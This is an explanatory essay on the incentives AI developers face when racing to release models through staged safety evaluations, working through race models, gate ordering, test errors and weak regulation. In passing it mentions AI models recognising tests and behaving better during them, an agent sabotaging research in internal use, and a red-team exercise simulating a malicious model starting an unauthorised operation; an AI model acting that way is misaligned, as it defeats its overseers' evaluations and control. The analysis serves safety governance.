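# Incentives for AI developers racing to release models through staged safety evaluations

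## Races, milestones and safety gates

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the other companies that build the most capable AI models compete to release better models first. Before a new model goes into use, they usually test it for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. A test is a safety gate if a bad result holds the model back. Getting through a gate takes money, staff, computing power and time that could otherwise go into finishing the model faster. How much a developer spends on safety depends on its rivals, how many gates there are, whether a model takes them one after another or all at once, how often they give a wrong answer, and who can grant a waiver. A waiver is a decision to go ahead although the model failed a gate, skipped it or faced a weakened version of it.

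A race, in this setting, is a competition in which reaching a milestone before rivals brings an extra reward, called the prize. The prize is smaller than the whole value of a release, since a developer that comes second still has a product to sell. It can still be large enough that a developer gives up a lot by being cautious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with contributions from over 100 experts, notes that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less careful competitor.

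### From training to general release

To build a new model, a developer first gathers and cleans text, images and other data. During pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips then adjust the model over weeks or months until it has a broad base of knowledge. In post-training, which is more labour-intensive, the developer alternates between refining the model and testing it. Finally, the developer adds the parts that turn the model into a product, such as a chat interface, web access and filters that block harmful requests.

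From here the model can pass three milestones, each of which gives it a new use. The first is internal use, when the company's own staff start using it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the governance of this stage, starts from the expectation that the most advanced systems will be used inside the companies that made them before anyone else sees them. Internal use benefits the developer even before any customer pays, because a model that can write code and run experiments speeds up work on its successor. The developer that has such a model first may therefore be first again next time. The second milestone is limited release to chosen customers or testers, usually over an online connection that the developer can cut if something goes wrong. The third is general release, which opens the model to anyone who wants it. Some developers also publish the model's weights, the numbers that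 make it up, and nobody can recall those afterwards.

A gate can come before any of these milestones, or earlier. The familiar place is just before general release, but METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) explains why this is too late for some dangers. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, points out that thieves can steal an unreleased model, employees can misuse it, and an AI agent (a model set up to carry out long tasks by itself) could sabotage research while still in internal use. METR therefore asks developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest, though it agrees that tests before release are still necessary. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* calls for safety guarantees before training starts.

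Rules have begun to reflect the earlier milestones. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2025) quotes the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, whose signatories commit to continue development, sale or use only if they find the risk acceptable. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to explain how they review their risk assessments before deploying a model or using it extensively in-house. Outsiders still know little about decisions on internal use, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts with the growing openness about public releases. In one exception, described by Wiblin in *Landmark new METR report*, a tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a malicious model and looking for ways to start an unauthorised AI operation within the company.

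Gates also differ in what a failure stops. In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett propose that when a model fails an evaluation, its developer should stop training and deploying it, suspend access to similar models already in use, and hold back the related research from publication. Other developers would stop similar work as well. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a much milder gate, where a regulator that finds a result unconvincing could ask for more tests, safeguards or post-training before the developer tries again. A developer that fails the first kind of gate could lose its place in the race, whereas failing the second may only delay it. Most existing gates are voluntary, and developers evaluate their own models. By METR's count, twelve companies had published safety policies by December 2025; nine of the policies included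 conditions for halting deployment and eight included conditions for halting development.

### Three kinds of safety work

Capability work makes a model more capable or finishes it sooner. Safety work is everything else relevant here, and it consists of three activities that a gate can affect differently.

Passing a safety gate can involve three kinds of work. The first is making the model less dangerous. A developer can filter the training data so that the model never learns how to make a pathogen, or build monitoring that catches misuse. The second is improving the test result, which may or may not change how dangerous the model is. The third is running the test, which includes writing the tasks, paying experts to attack the model, and waiting for the results.

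Passing a safety gate depends on the evaluation result. A model's danger affects the decision only as far as it shows up in that result, and a developer in a hurry has reason to look for the easiest way to pass. The general principle is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) applies this law to safety evaluations of language models. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) gives an example from outside the AI laboratories, in which developers tuned classifiers to pass a fairness test on demographic groups while the classifiers went on discriminating through other variables.

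*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, 2026) shows how poorly a benchmark score can measure safety. In R-Judge, one of the benchmarks it audits, a model reads records of AI agents at work and judges whether they are safe. A model that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results, even though all five could tell safe from unsafe to some degree. A pass mark of 0.69 would fail those five models but pass one that always answers "unsafe".

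A model's danger can also change while its score stays the same. Bengio and colleagues report a study in which researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a conspiracy theory or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark results stayed close to those of more reliable models. A developer that paid to undo this damage would have gained nothing at a gate that used those benchmarks.

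A model passes a dangerous-capabilities test when the testers fail to find the capability, which gives developers an incentive to test less thoroughly. Thorough testers remove the model's habit of refusing, give it tools and train it on the task. METR notes that without such effort, an evaluation may seriously underestimate what the model can do. Seven of the twelve policies commit the developer to this effort. Testing also takes time, and Alaga and Schuett expect some developers to skip evaluations for that reason alone.

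Shorter safety tests would reduce the cost of evaluation. According to *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), evaluators can cut several safety benchmarks by 97 to 99 per cent, which makes it more practical to test a model throughout development rather than only at the end. The shortened tests reproduce the scores of the full ones, but this does not show that either score predicts how safe a model will be in use.

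### Two developers and two gates

In a simple example, two developers, A and B, each have a nearly ready model. Each model faces two gates, one that tests for dangerous capabilities and one that tests safeguards by having attackers try to get past the model's refusals and filters. The first developer to reach general release wins the prize.

The two tests reflect published safety policies. As Bengio and colleagues describe them, these policies commonly require a capabilities evaluation before the developer adds protections. Once the protections are in place, they require an analysis of the remaining risk or a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough to operate). The example simplifies this by requiring a model to pass both tests. Under many real policies, a model that shows a dangerous capability can still go forward if the safeguards are strong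 enough, so the first test often determines how demanding the second one is.

The gates are sequential if A's model must pass one before it can attempt the next. The model takes the capabilities test, goes into limited release if it passes, and only then faces the safeguards test required for general release. The gates are parallel if A submits the model to both tests at the same time and may release it once it has passed both. Parallel gates differ from an average score, which lets an excellent result on one test make up for a poor result on the other. *AI Deployment Authorisation* proposes separate requirements so that high accuracy cannot compensate for weak human control of the system.

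Either gate can let an unsafe model through (a false pass) or stop a safe one (a false fail). Alaga and Schuett use the usual statistical term, "false negative", for a dangerous model that passes. A stricter pass mark catches more unsafe models but also stops more safe ones. Some errors come from random variation in test results. Repeating an attack exercise with different attackers, more rounds or better tools may change the outcome even though the model is the same, and Bengio and colleagues cite research that casts doubt on whether such exercises give reproducible results at all. Repetition does not fix errors that aren't random, such as those from a benchmark that measures the wrong thing. A model that recognises a test and behaves better during it may also do so every time.

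Suppose each of two gates passes a model it should stop one time in five, and stops a model it should pass one time in ten. If the errors are independent, a model that should fail both tests passes both only 4 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2), but a model that should pass both fails at least one 19 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). If the errors have a common cause, such as a model that recognises both tests, the second gate may add almost nothing, leaving the chance of a false pass near 20 per cent. This arithmetic is the same whether the gates are sequential or parallel, but the order affects how much developer A has already learned and spent when it decides how hard to prepare for the second test.

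### Two tools for predicting what developers do

A's best choice depends on B's, and vice versa. The standard approach is to look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither developer would gain by changing only its own.

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), two companies race without safety gates. In every round, each chooses between Safe development, which moves it forward by 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moves it forward by 1.5. The race lasts nine rounds on average. Unsafe choices earn more in each round but add to a private risk that the company will lose all its earnings at the end, including the prize. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives the equilibria of such a race for companies that stick to one course throughout. The table shows one company's average earnings at two levels of risk, calculated from that paper's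 formulas.

| The company's own choice | Rival always Safe | Rival always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| Always Unsafe, 30% risk of losing everything | 85.1 | 47.6 |
| Always Unsafe, 70% risk of losing everything | 36.5 | 20.4 |

At a risk of 30 per cent, a company gets a higher payoff from choosing Unsafe whatever its rival does. The only equilibrium, the outcome where choices are predicted to settle, is for both companies to choose Unsafe, even though each then gets 47.6 instead of the 59 it would get if both chose Safe. At 70 per cent, both choosing Safe and both choosing Unsafe are equilibria. A company does best to choose Safe if its rival does, but if its rival chooses Unsafe, it gets 20.4 from Unsafe and only 5.4 from Safe. Each may therefore choose Unsafe because it expects the other to. Both choosing Unsafe is the only equilibrium below a risk of about 51.5 per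 cent, and both choosing Safe is the only one above about 92.1 per cent.

Analysing sequential gates requires a second tool, backward reasoning, which starts from the last decision and works towards the first. This example ignores B and assumes that general release is worth 100 to A. At the second gate, the safeguards test, safety work costs 20 and raises A's chance of passing from 40 to 80 per cent. A expects 80 − 20 = 60 with the work and 40 without it, so A will do the work, and reaching this gate is worth 60. At the first gate, the capabilities test, safety work also costs 20 and raises the chance of passing from 50 to 75 per cent. Since passing is worth 60, A expects 45 − 20 = 25 with the work and 30 without it, so A skips it. If A had treated the first gate as if it led straight to general release, it would have done the work, expecting 55 with it and 50 without.

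With B back in the model, we need both tools, because the value of general release depends on whether B has already reached it. We find the equilibrium at the last gate for each position the two developers could be in, then use those values to find the equilibrium one gate earlier. Economists call the result a subgame-perfect equilibrium. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) uses it to study pacing, which means holding capability back so that it does not advance faster than safety.

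Most of the formal results that bear on A and B come from the general theory of contests and research races, in which economists study rivals who put effort into winning a prize or being first to an invention. Few of these models were designed for AI, and how far their results apply here depends on whether they include rivals, several gates and noisy tests. The Safe-or-Unsafe race has rivals, but its danger is a lottery at the end rather than a test that a company could prepare for. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* has two rival firms and a safety threshold that rises at a fixed rate, but the threshold represents the state of safety research or of public institutions, not a test that a particular AI model can fail. A model with one firm and two noisy tests could give the odds at each gate, but without a rival it would have to treat the loss from a month's delay as a fixed number, when A's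 loss depends on how close B is.

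## Why competition reduces safety work, and what one pass mark changes

Even without a gate, a developer has some incentive to make its model safe, because a disaster would hurt the developer too. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gave an early formal answer to how much of that incentive remains when a rival is close behind, and the answer is simple enough to derive in full.

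### A race without gates

In this model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ. Each team also chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). A team's score is c − s, and the highest score wins. Safety costs no money in the model, but it lowers a team's score and can therefore make the team lose the race.

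The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference, since their systems never go into use. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues think this assumption fits AI research better than it seems, because an organisation may know its staff and budget well and still have no idea how hard the problem is. All the teams are then in the same position, so they choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n.

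Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e, since the AI works with probability s and the team prefers its own success to the rival's by e. The gain is therefore εse/μ. The cost arises only if the team would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/n, and in that case a disaster is more likely by ε. That makes the cost ε/n. In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal:

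s = μ/(en), as long as μ is below en. Otherwise s = 1.

With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose a safety of 0.5, which gives a 50 per cent chance of disaster. Five teams each choose 0.2, which raises the chance to 80 per cent. A team's gain from a small cut in safety is the same however many teams compete, but the harm it can expect from the cut falls as teams are added. A team's own safety level matters only if it wins, and a team in a field of five expects to lose four times in five.

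Teams are more tempted to cut safety when μ is small. If μ is large, the teams differ widely in capability, so a small cut rarely changes the winner. If μ is close to zero, even the smallest cut can decide the race, and the teams take no precautions. The model's predictions therefore depend heavily on a number that nobody can observe. The forum post *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* similarly criticizes an even simpler two-player model, arguing that its race to cut safety results from unrealistic assumptions.

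Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for better-informed teams. If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), capped at 1, so weaker teams take more risk than stronger ones. If everyone's capability is public, the leading team always wins, and it chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. At that level, the runner-up no longer gains by choosing less safety than the leader. The table gives the chance of disaster at μ = 1, calculated from the paper's formulas.

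| What the teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% |

In this model, teams are never less safe when they know nothing than when they have either kind of knowledge. The level of enmity determines which kind is less safe. In the last column, teams that know about each other are safer than teams that know only about themselves. Lower enmity always helps, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing it by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

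### Does each extra rival add danger?

Safety work usually takes money, staff and chips. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at or beyond the human level. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe. In the model, when more firms share a fixed pool of industry resources, more of the pool goes into speed and the risk of catastrophe on arrival increases. This agrees with the calculation for two and five teams.

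They also find a critical market size above which firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would also hit a firm that had stayed out of the race, so the firm may as well take part and hope to win. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk reverses at the same critical size. Below that size, more resources may make the outcome safer, because a firm can then pay for both kinds of work.

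*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models an extreme case of this argument, in which two players choose when to deploy a technology whose failure would ruin both of them, whoever caused it. The damage from failure counts equally against deploying and waiting, so it cancels out when players compare the two. A bigger catastrophe therefore does not slow the race, and it widens the range of conditions in which players deploy at a loss.

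I would not read this as a general law about shared risk, because it depends on what waiting achieves. In Tan's model, the rival deploys anyway, so caution does not protect a player. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team's caution protects everyone whenever that team wins, so fear of disaster still restrains it somewhat. Tan also discusses a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint is stable if the harm from a misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. Players in that model choose whether to race at all, whereas Tan's model starts with the race already under way.

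*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025), by one of the same economists, gives a counterexample to the claim that more rivals mean more danger. In its model, each player chooses how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make a player more competitive, but a catastrophe follows if the loosest player crosses a threshold that nobody knows in advance. A player stricter than the loosest one becomes less competitive without making anybody safer, so in any equilibrium where players do not randomise, they all choose the same level. The player that most wants to win determines which levels can be equilibria. Everyone choosing the loosest possible level is always an equilibrium, though players who can coordinate may settle on a better one.

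With N players, the gain from loosening restrictions a little is proportional to (N − 1)/N². This falls from 0.25 with two players to 0.16 with five, because a small advantage is less likely to decide the winner when there are more players. As long as the prize is small relative to the loss from a catastrophe, two players are the worst case. Polborn reaches a different conclusion from Armstrong and colleagues because they make different assumptions about what happens to the losers' systems. In Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 race, a losing team's system disappears, so each team discounts the risk from its own recklessness by its chance of losing. In Polborn's contest, every player's system is in use, and the player that loosens its restrictions the most bears the full extra risk whether it wins or loses.

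Polborn's assumption fits the current AI race better, because the companies all have models on the market at once. The older assumption would fit a race to build a single decisive system. The conclusion that fewer developers would be safer therefore depends on the kind of race, and it is weakest where several dangerous products coexist.

### The price of a month's delay

Unlike these models, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) shows how much each motive contributes to the hurry. In its model, three AI companies each choose what share of their computing power to devote to capability research during a dangerous period. The period begins when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. If any company causes a catastrophe, all three lose their stakes. Delay gives safety research more time, and Gan measures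 the benefit of delay as the reduction in cumulative hazard per extra month.

A company accepts another month only if the benefit reaches a certain hurdle:

hurdle = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of companies, and r is the monthly discount rate, which measures impatience. π is the prize's share of everything the companies stand to earn at the end, and κ measures how strongly an earlier arrival improves the odds of winning the prize. Gan sets N = 3, r = 0.25 per cent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, which gives a hurdle of about 8.3 per cent a month.

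Impatience accounts for 0.25 of those 8.25 points. Another 0.5 arises because each company counts only a third of the hazard that its own research adds. The remaining 7.5 come from the contest for the prize. If one rule set the same research share for all three companies, none could get ahead by hurrying, and they would jointly accept any month worth more than 0.25 per cent.

Racing companies cross the dangerous period in 18 months with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, whereas companies under the common rule take 69 months and face a 6 per cent chance. The share of that gap in risk due to the contest depends on which motive is removed first. When Gan removes the contest first, the chance of catastrophe falls to 12 per cent, which closes 91 per cent of the gap. When Gan first makes each company count all of its own hazard, the chance falls to 33 per cent, and the contest accounts for only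 the remaining 39 per cent of the gap. Neither order is the right one, because the two motives multiply each other. The contest's share averages 65 per cent across the two orders, or 44 per cent in a version where full-speed development carries a 25 per cent risk.

Gan inferred the strength of the contest, κ, rather than measuring it. The calibration assumes that racing companies put half their computing power into research and sets κ to make this an equilibrium, so the contest accounts for whatever impatience and shared risk do not explain. The 18 months and the 75 per cent are judgments from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The exercise does show that, within this model, impatience and shared risk are far too weak to produce a race at that speed.

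Here too, the hurdle rises with the number of companies, from 5.0 per cent a month for two to 10.6 per cent for four. This result assumes that adding a company splits the total hazard at a given research share into smaller parts without changing the total. If each company instead carries a fixed amount of hazard, its research share can fall as more companies join, although total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

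### Hurrying and waiting

A developer can also gain from letting a competitor deploy first. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies two firms that can deploy a model now or spend a period on a private test and deploy it later. A firm alone in the market earns 1 per period from a safe model. An unsafe model costs the firm a liability L, and the firm then withdraws it. If one firm deploys first and its model proves safe, that firm keeps more than half of the market when the other enters.

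In an invented example, two firms each have a model with a 40 per cent chance of being unsafe, and L is 1.6. The models are so alike that either both are safe or both are unsafe. The private test is perfect, and the firms value the two periods equally. A firm that deploys alone at once expects to lose 0.04 in the first period (0.6 − 0.4 × 1.6). However, if the early start raises its later market share from 50 to 70 per cent, it gains 0.12 (0.6 × 0.2). Both firms therefore deploy without testing, and each expects to earn 0.28 instead of the 0.30 it would expect if both tested.

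At a liability of 1.9, the expected loss for a firm that deploys early alone grows to 0.16, which is more than the early start is worth. If both firms deploy early, they share the market and the loss, so each firm's expected loss is only 0.08. Each firm now does what it expects its rival to do, whether that is deploying early or testing. Choi and colleagues call the bad outcome, in which both deploy early, a race driven by the fear of missing out. At a liability of 2.2, both firms test regardless of what they expect the other to do.

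When private tests are worse, a firm can gain by waiting for its rival to deploy first. Suppose the chance of an unsafe model is 42 per cent, L is 2, and the test misses a quarter of unsafe models. One firm deploys while the other waits. Because the models are alike, the first firm's deployment shows whether the second firm's model is safe, and the firm that waited expects to earn slightly more (0.17 against 0.15). With a perfect test, both firms would have waited and tested.

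Waiting of this kind is not the same as safety work. When the models are identical, the firm that waits has no use for its own test, because the first release has already tested the model on the public. The argument also assumes that the firm can withdraw a bad model without lasting harm, which is doubtful if the weights are public or the model has already helped someone build a weapon. And the firm considers only its own liability, which may be a small part of the damage. Bengio and colleagues point out that private firms have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

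More generally, as the chance of an unsafe model rises, the firms move from deploying too early to deploying less than would maximise their joint profit, and then to not deploying early at all. With a perfect test, more similar models make a race more likely, because both are then more often safe and the two firms more often compete for the same market. Better tests do not consistently make a race more or less likely.

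### Adding one accurate gate

In the earlier two-team race with μ = 1 and e = 1, both teams choose a safety of 0.5. This part adds one gate before release. The gate measures s exactly, causes no delay of its own and passes a model only if s is at least 0.6. The paper by Armstrong and colleagues has no gates, so the figures here are a new calculation from its equations.

Both teams would like to set safety below 0.6, because at that level a small cut gains them 0.6 per unit of safety (se/μ) and loses them only 0.5 (1/n). The pass mark prevents the cut, so both teams stay at exactly 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls from 50 to 40 per cent. With five teams, the same pass mark would lower it from 80 to 40 per cent, because competition had pushed safety further down.

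The gate also makes both teams better off. Each still wins half the time, but its expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.30 because the prize is more likely to be worth having. Promises to do more safety work would not have achieved this, because each team would have gained by doing slightly less than it promised. Bueno de Mesquita drew a similar conclusion from the 2026 model, telling UChicago Harris that firms may support industry-wide rules because common constraints reduce the pressure to keep pace with rivals.

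Suppose the gate binds only A, which must reach 0.6, while B knows this and can choose freely. B then picks about 0.56, up from 0.5, because A's caution reduces B's need to cut corners. The chance of disaster is about 42 per cent. A wins only 46 per cent of the time, but its payoff rises from 0.25 to about 0.28. A binding commitment can therefore benefit the team that makes it even when its rival makes none. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm that credibly commits to caution can lead its competitors to slow down.

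Slowing only one company helps much less in Gan's model than in the two-team example. If one of Gan's three companies adopts the slow pace that a common rule would set, its rivals cut their research share only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. This is about a quarter of the reduction achieved when the rule binds everyone. In the two-team example, binding A alone achieves about four fifths of the full improvement. The results differ partly because A makes a smaller change, from 0.5 to 0.6, and partly because two unrestrained companies in Gan's model can still cause the catastrophe whatever the third does. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the threat of a future race can give both firms a reason to keep pacing without an outside rule.

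The accurate gate also explains why safety work stops at the mark. Imagine that A considers a safety of 0.7 while B stays at 0.6. A's chance of winning falls from 50 to 40.5 per cent and its payoff from 0.30 to about 0.28. Nothing at the gate compensates A for the extra care, because a model that passes comfortably gets the same release as one that barely passes. Above the mark only the race matters, and the race pulls safety down. (A noisy test changes this, since a developer may then aim above the mark to avoid failing by bad luck.)

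A pass mark of 0.4 would not affect these two teams, who already choose a safety level of 0.5, but it would require five competing teams to exceed the 0.2 they would otherwise choose. Whoever sets the mark therefore has to know how much safety the teams would choose without it, and that changes with every new competitor.

### Work that the gate does not test

In the two-team example, safety is a single number, and the gate measures all of it. Real safety work has many parts, and a gate that tests only one can draw effort away from the rest. The standard analysis of this problem is Holmström and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), which considers an employer who can measure only some of a worker's tasks. If the tasks compete for the same time and attention, a stronger reward for the measured tasks reduces effort on the others. The employer may then do better paying a flat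 wage than offering a bonus for the measured tasks.

A safety team faces the same choice. Let x be the hours it spends on something the gate tests, such as refusals of requests about pathogens, and y the hours it spends on something the gate does not test, such as monitoring how staff use the model internally. Assume that the developer's own benefit is 6x − x²/2 from x and 6y − y²/2 from y, and that the cost of both together is (x + y)²/2, so each extra hour costs more than the last. The numbers are invented, but it is common for each extra hour of work to bring less benefit and cost more.

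Without a gate, the developer chooses x = y = 2. If passing requires x = 4, each further hour of y costs the developer more, so it cuts y to 1. Total safety work rises from 4 to 5, and a regulator who counts hours or spending would see an improvement. The model is safer if the two kinds of work add up, but less safe if a single weak point is enough to cause an accident, because the weakest point has fallen from 2 to 1.

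The effect is harsher when the safety team is fixed in size, because moving all four units of staff time to the tested work leaves none for monitoring. But a tool that the developer builds to pass the test may also make the untested work easier, as logging software might, and then y would rise. A narrow gate is therefore most worrying where the two kinds of work need the same scarce people and share few tools.

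The bonus in the 1991 analysis keeps rewarding measured work however much the developer does, while a gate stops rewarding it once the model has passed. The gate's harm to untested work is therefore limited by how far the pass mark lies above what the developer would have done anyway, and raising the mark on one test increases that harm.

Developers can also respond to a safety rule by speeding up capability research. Gan reruns the three-company model with a minimum share of computing power for safety, a rule about effort rather than results. When the companies must each devote 25 per cent of their computing power to safety instead of 5 per cent, they also raise capability research from 50 to 75 per cent and take both increases from the share that serves customers. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 54 per cent. If the companies kept to a common research share instead of speeding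 up, the same safety effort would bring it down to about 4 per cent. Gan compares this to the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, which calls for internal controls and outside audits but sets no limit on speed.

This result relies on a favourable assumption in Gan's payoffs, that companies earn nothing from serving customers. They therefore lose nothing by taking computing power away from that service. A company that depends on subscription revenue would be less free to do so, and the offsetting rise in research would probably be smaller.

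### When a weak standard lowers safety

So far, a low pass mark has at worst had no effect, but *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that it can do harm. In the paper's model, two companies work on the same product in turn. A general-purpose developer builds a model and brings its safety to a level β₀. A specialist then adapts the model for a particular use, such as medical screening, and can raise its safety further to β₁. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue.

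In the simplest version, revenue equals β₁, the developer's cost is β₀², and the specialist's cost is (β₁ − β₀)². If the two companies split revenue evenly, the outcome can be found by working backwards from the specialist's decision. An extra unit of safety earns the specialist 0.5, so it adds safety until its marginal cost is also 0.5, which happens 0.25 above the developer's level. By the same reasoning, the developer stops at 0.25. The final product has a safety level of 0.50, and each company earns 0.1875 after costs.

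Now a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49, just under what the two companies already deliver, and requires nothing of the developer. If the developer does no safety work, the specialist has to supply the whole 0.49. The specialist then makes a profit of only 0.005, which is still better than leaving the market. The developer earns 0.245 instead of 0.1875 while spending nothing on safety, and the product's safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

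Laufer and colleagues use a standard of 0.49 as the example in their proof, which lowers safety by only 0.01, but the same equations give larger drops for weaker standards. With an even split, every standard between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety to exactly the required level, so a standard of 0.38 reduces safety by almost a quarter from what the companies would have provided without the rule. Below 0.375, the developer earns more by contributing as before, so the rule has no effect.

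Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this shape, some harmful standard exists for any revenue split that gives both sides a share. The range of harmful standards is wider when the developer's share is larger. They also find the effect in simulations where companies choose performance as well as safety. In one simulation, a standard for three specialists lowers safety in two of the three fields.

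But the argument holds only if several conditions are met at once. Companies must already do some safety work without regulation because customers pay for it; otherwise there is none to withdraw. The upstream company must move first and be able to rely on the downstream one to make up the difference. The specialist must have enough profit to absorb the extra cost, and the standard must apply only to the specialist. Without a supply chain, as in the race between A and B, a pass mark of 0.4 leaves safety at 0.5, because neither team can hand its work to the other.

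The model also has only one general-purpose developer. A specialist with several base models to choose from could leave a supplier that stopped doing safety work, which would limit how much of that work the supplier could cut. The model includes neither a race between developers nor test noise, so its result is best read as a warning about where a gate is placed in the chain from developer to user. The closest case in practice would be a rule that requires testing of medical or legal products built on a general model but exempts the model itself.

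Laufer and colleagues prove that a standard cannot lower safety if it is at or above the level the companies would have reached unregulated. Such a standard can still be unfair to the specialist. When a standard of 0.6 applies to the specialist alone, again with an even split, the developer contributes about 0.05, just enough for the specialist to break even. Above a standard of 2, no level of contribution lets both companies profit, so the product is never released.

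Putting a standard on both companies works better. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1.0, final safety doubles from 0.50 to 1.0 and each company earns 0.25, up from 0.1875. Each would have liked the other to do more from the start but could not trust it to follow through, and the two standards make the extra work mandatory. Laufer and colleagues prove that, in the simple model, a small enough increase in both requirements above the unregulated levels always raises safety and both companies' earnings, however revenue is divided, as long as both receive a share.

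## Gates passed one after another

A single accurate gate gives a developer a reason to do safety work up to the pass mark. In the example with two sequential gates, developer A skipped the work at the first gate because passing it was worth less than a release. Developer A could only do the work or skip it. When a developer can also choose how much work to do, the same backward reasoning shows how much less it does for the first gate.

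### Solving two gates backwards

Suppose a developer without rivals faces two gates in sequence, and general release is worth 1 to it. At each gate, the developer chooses its chance of passing, p, and pays 1.25p³/3 for the necessary safety work. The gates make no mistakes, so p is also the chance that the work makes the model safe enough. The figures are invented for illustration. The cost rises faster as p increases, so raising p from 0 to 50 per cent costs about 0.05, while raising it from 50 to 90 per cent costs another 0.25.

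If passing a gate is worth V, the developer expects pV − 1.25p³/3. It gains by raising p until the next small increase costs as much as it brings in, which happens when V = 1.25p². So:

p = √(V/1.25)

At that point the safety work costs a third of pV, and the developer keeps the other two thirds.

At the second gate, V is 1, and the developer chooses p = 0.89 and expects 0.60 after costs. Passing the first gate is therefore worth only 0.60, so the developer chooses only p = 0.69 there.

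| | Value of passing | Chance of passing | Cost of safety work | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gate | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| Second gate | 1 | 0.89 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The developer gets through both gates 62 per cent of the time. It puts more than twice as much work into the second gate as into the first, although the two are equally hard. It would put even less work into a third gate placed before these two. Passing that gate would be worth 0.27, the developer would choose a 0.47 chance of passing it, and only 29 per cent of models would reach general release.

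Part of this pattern is just good budgeting. A developer that fails the first gate never pays the 0.30 for the second, so it makes sense to hold money back until the first result is in. On average it spends 0.34 on safety work instead of the 0.44 it would spend if it always paid for both. (Parallel gates take this saving away, because the developer has to prepare for both before it knows either result.)

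From society's point of view, though, the early gate gets too little. Suppose a safe release is worth 1.25 once we include benefits to people who pay the developer nothing. The same calculation gives a chance of 1.00 at the second gate and 0.82 at the first. The developer falls short by 11 per cent at the second gate and by 15 per cent at the first, because the benefit it ignores at the first gate includes the benefit it ignores at the second.

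If the gates are accurate, doing too little safety work causes more models to fail but doesn't lead to more unsafe releases. It becomes dangerous when a gate can pass an unsafe model or someone can waive a failure. The example also assumes that work done for the first gate doesn't help at the second. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data might help at both, which would give a developer more reason to do it early.

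### Income from limited release

If passing the first gate allows a limited release, the developer can start earning income at that point. The effect on safety work depends on whether this income adds to the value of general release or replaces part of it.

| What the developer earns | Chance at first gate | Chance at second gate | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at general release | 0.69 | 0.89 | 62% |
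| 0.2 at limited release, then 1 more at general release | 0.80 | 0.89 | 71% |
| 0.2 at limited release, then 0.8 more at general release | 0.71 | 0.80 | 57% |

In the middle row, the extra 0.2 raises the value of passing the first gate from 0.60 to 0.80 and changes nothing at the second gate. The last row describes a developer whose early customers keep paying even if the model fails the second gate. General release is still worth 1 in total, but the developer already has 0.2 of that, so passing the second gate adds only 0.8. The developer works a little harder at the first gate and noticeably less hard at the second. Fewer models pass both gates, but the developer is better off than without limited release (0.30 against 0.27).

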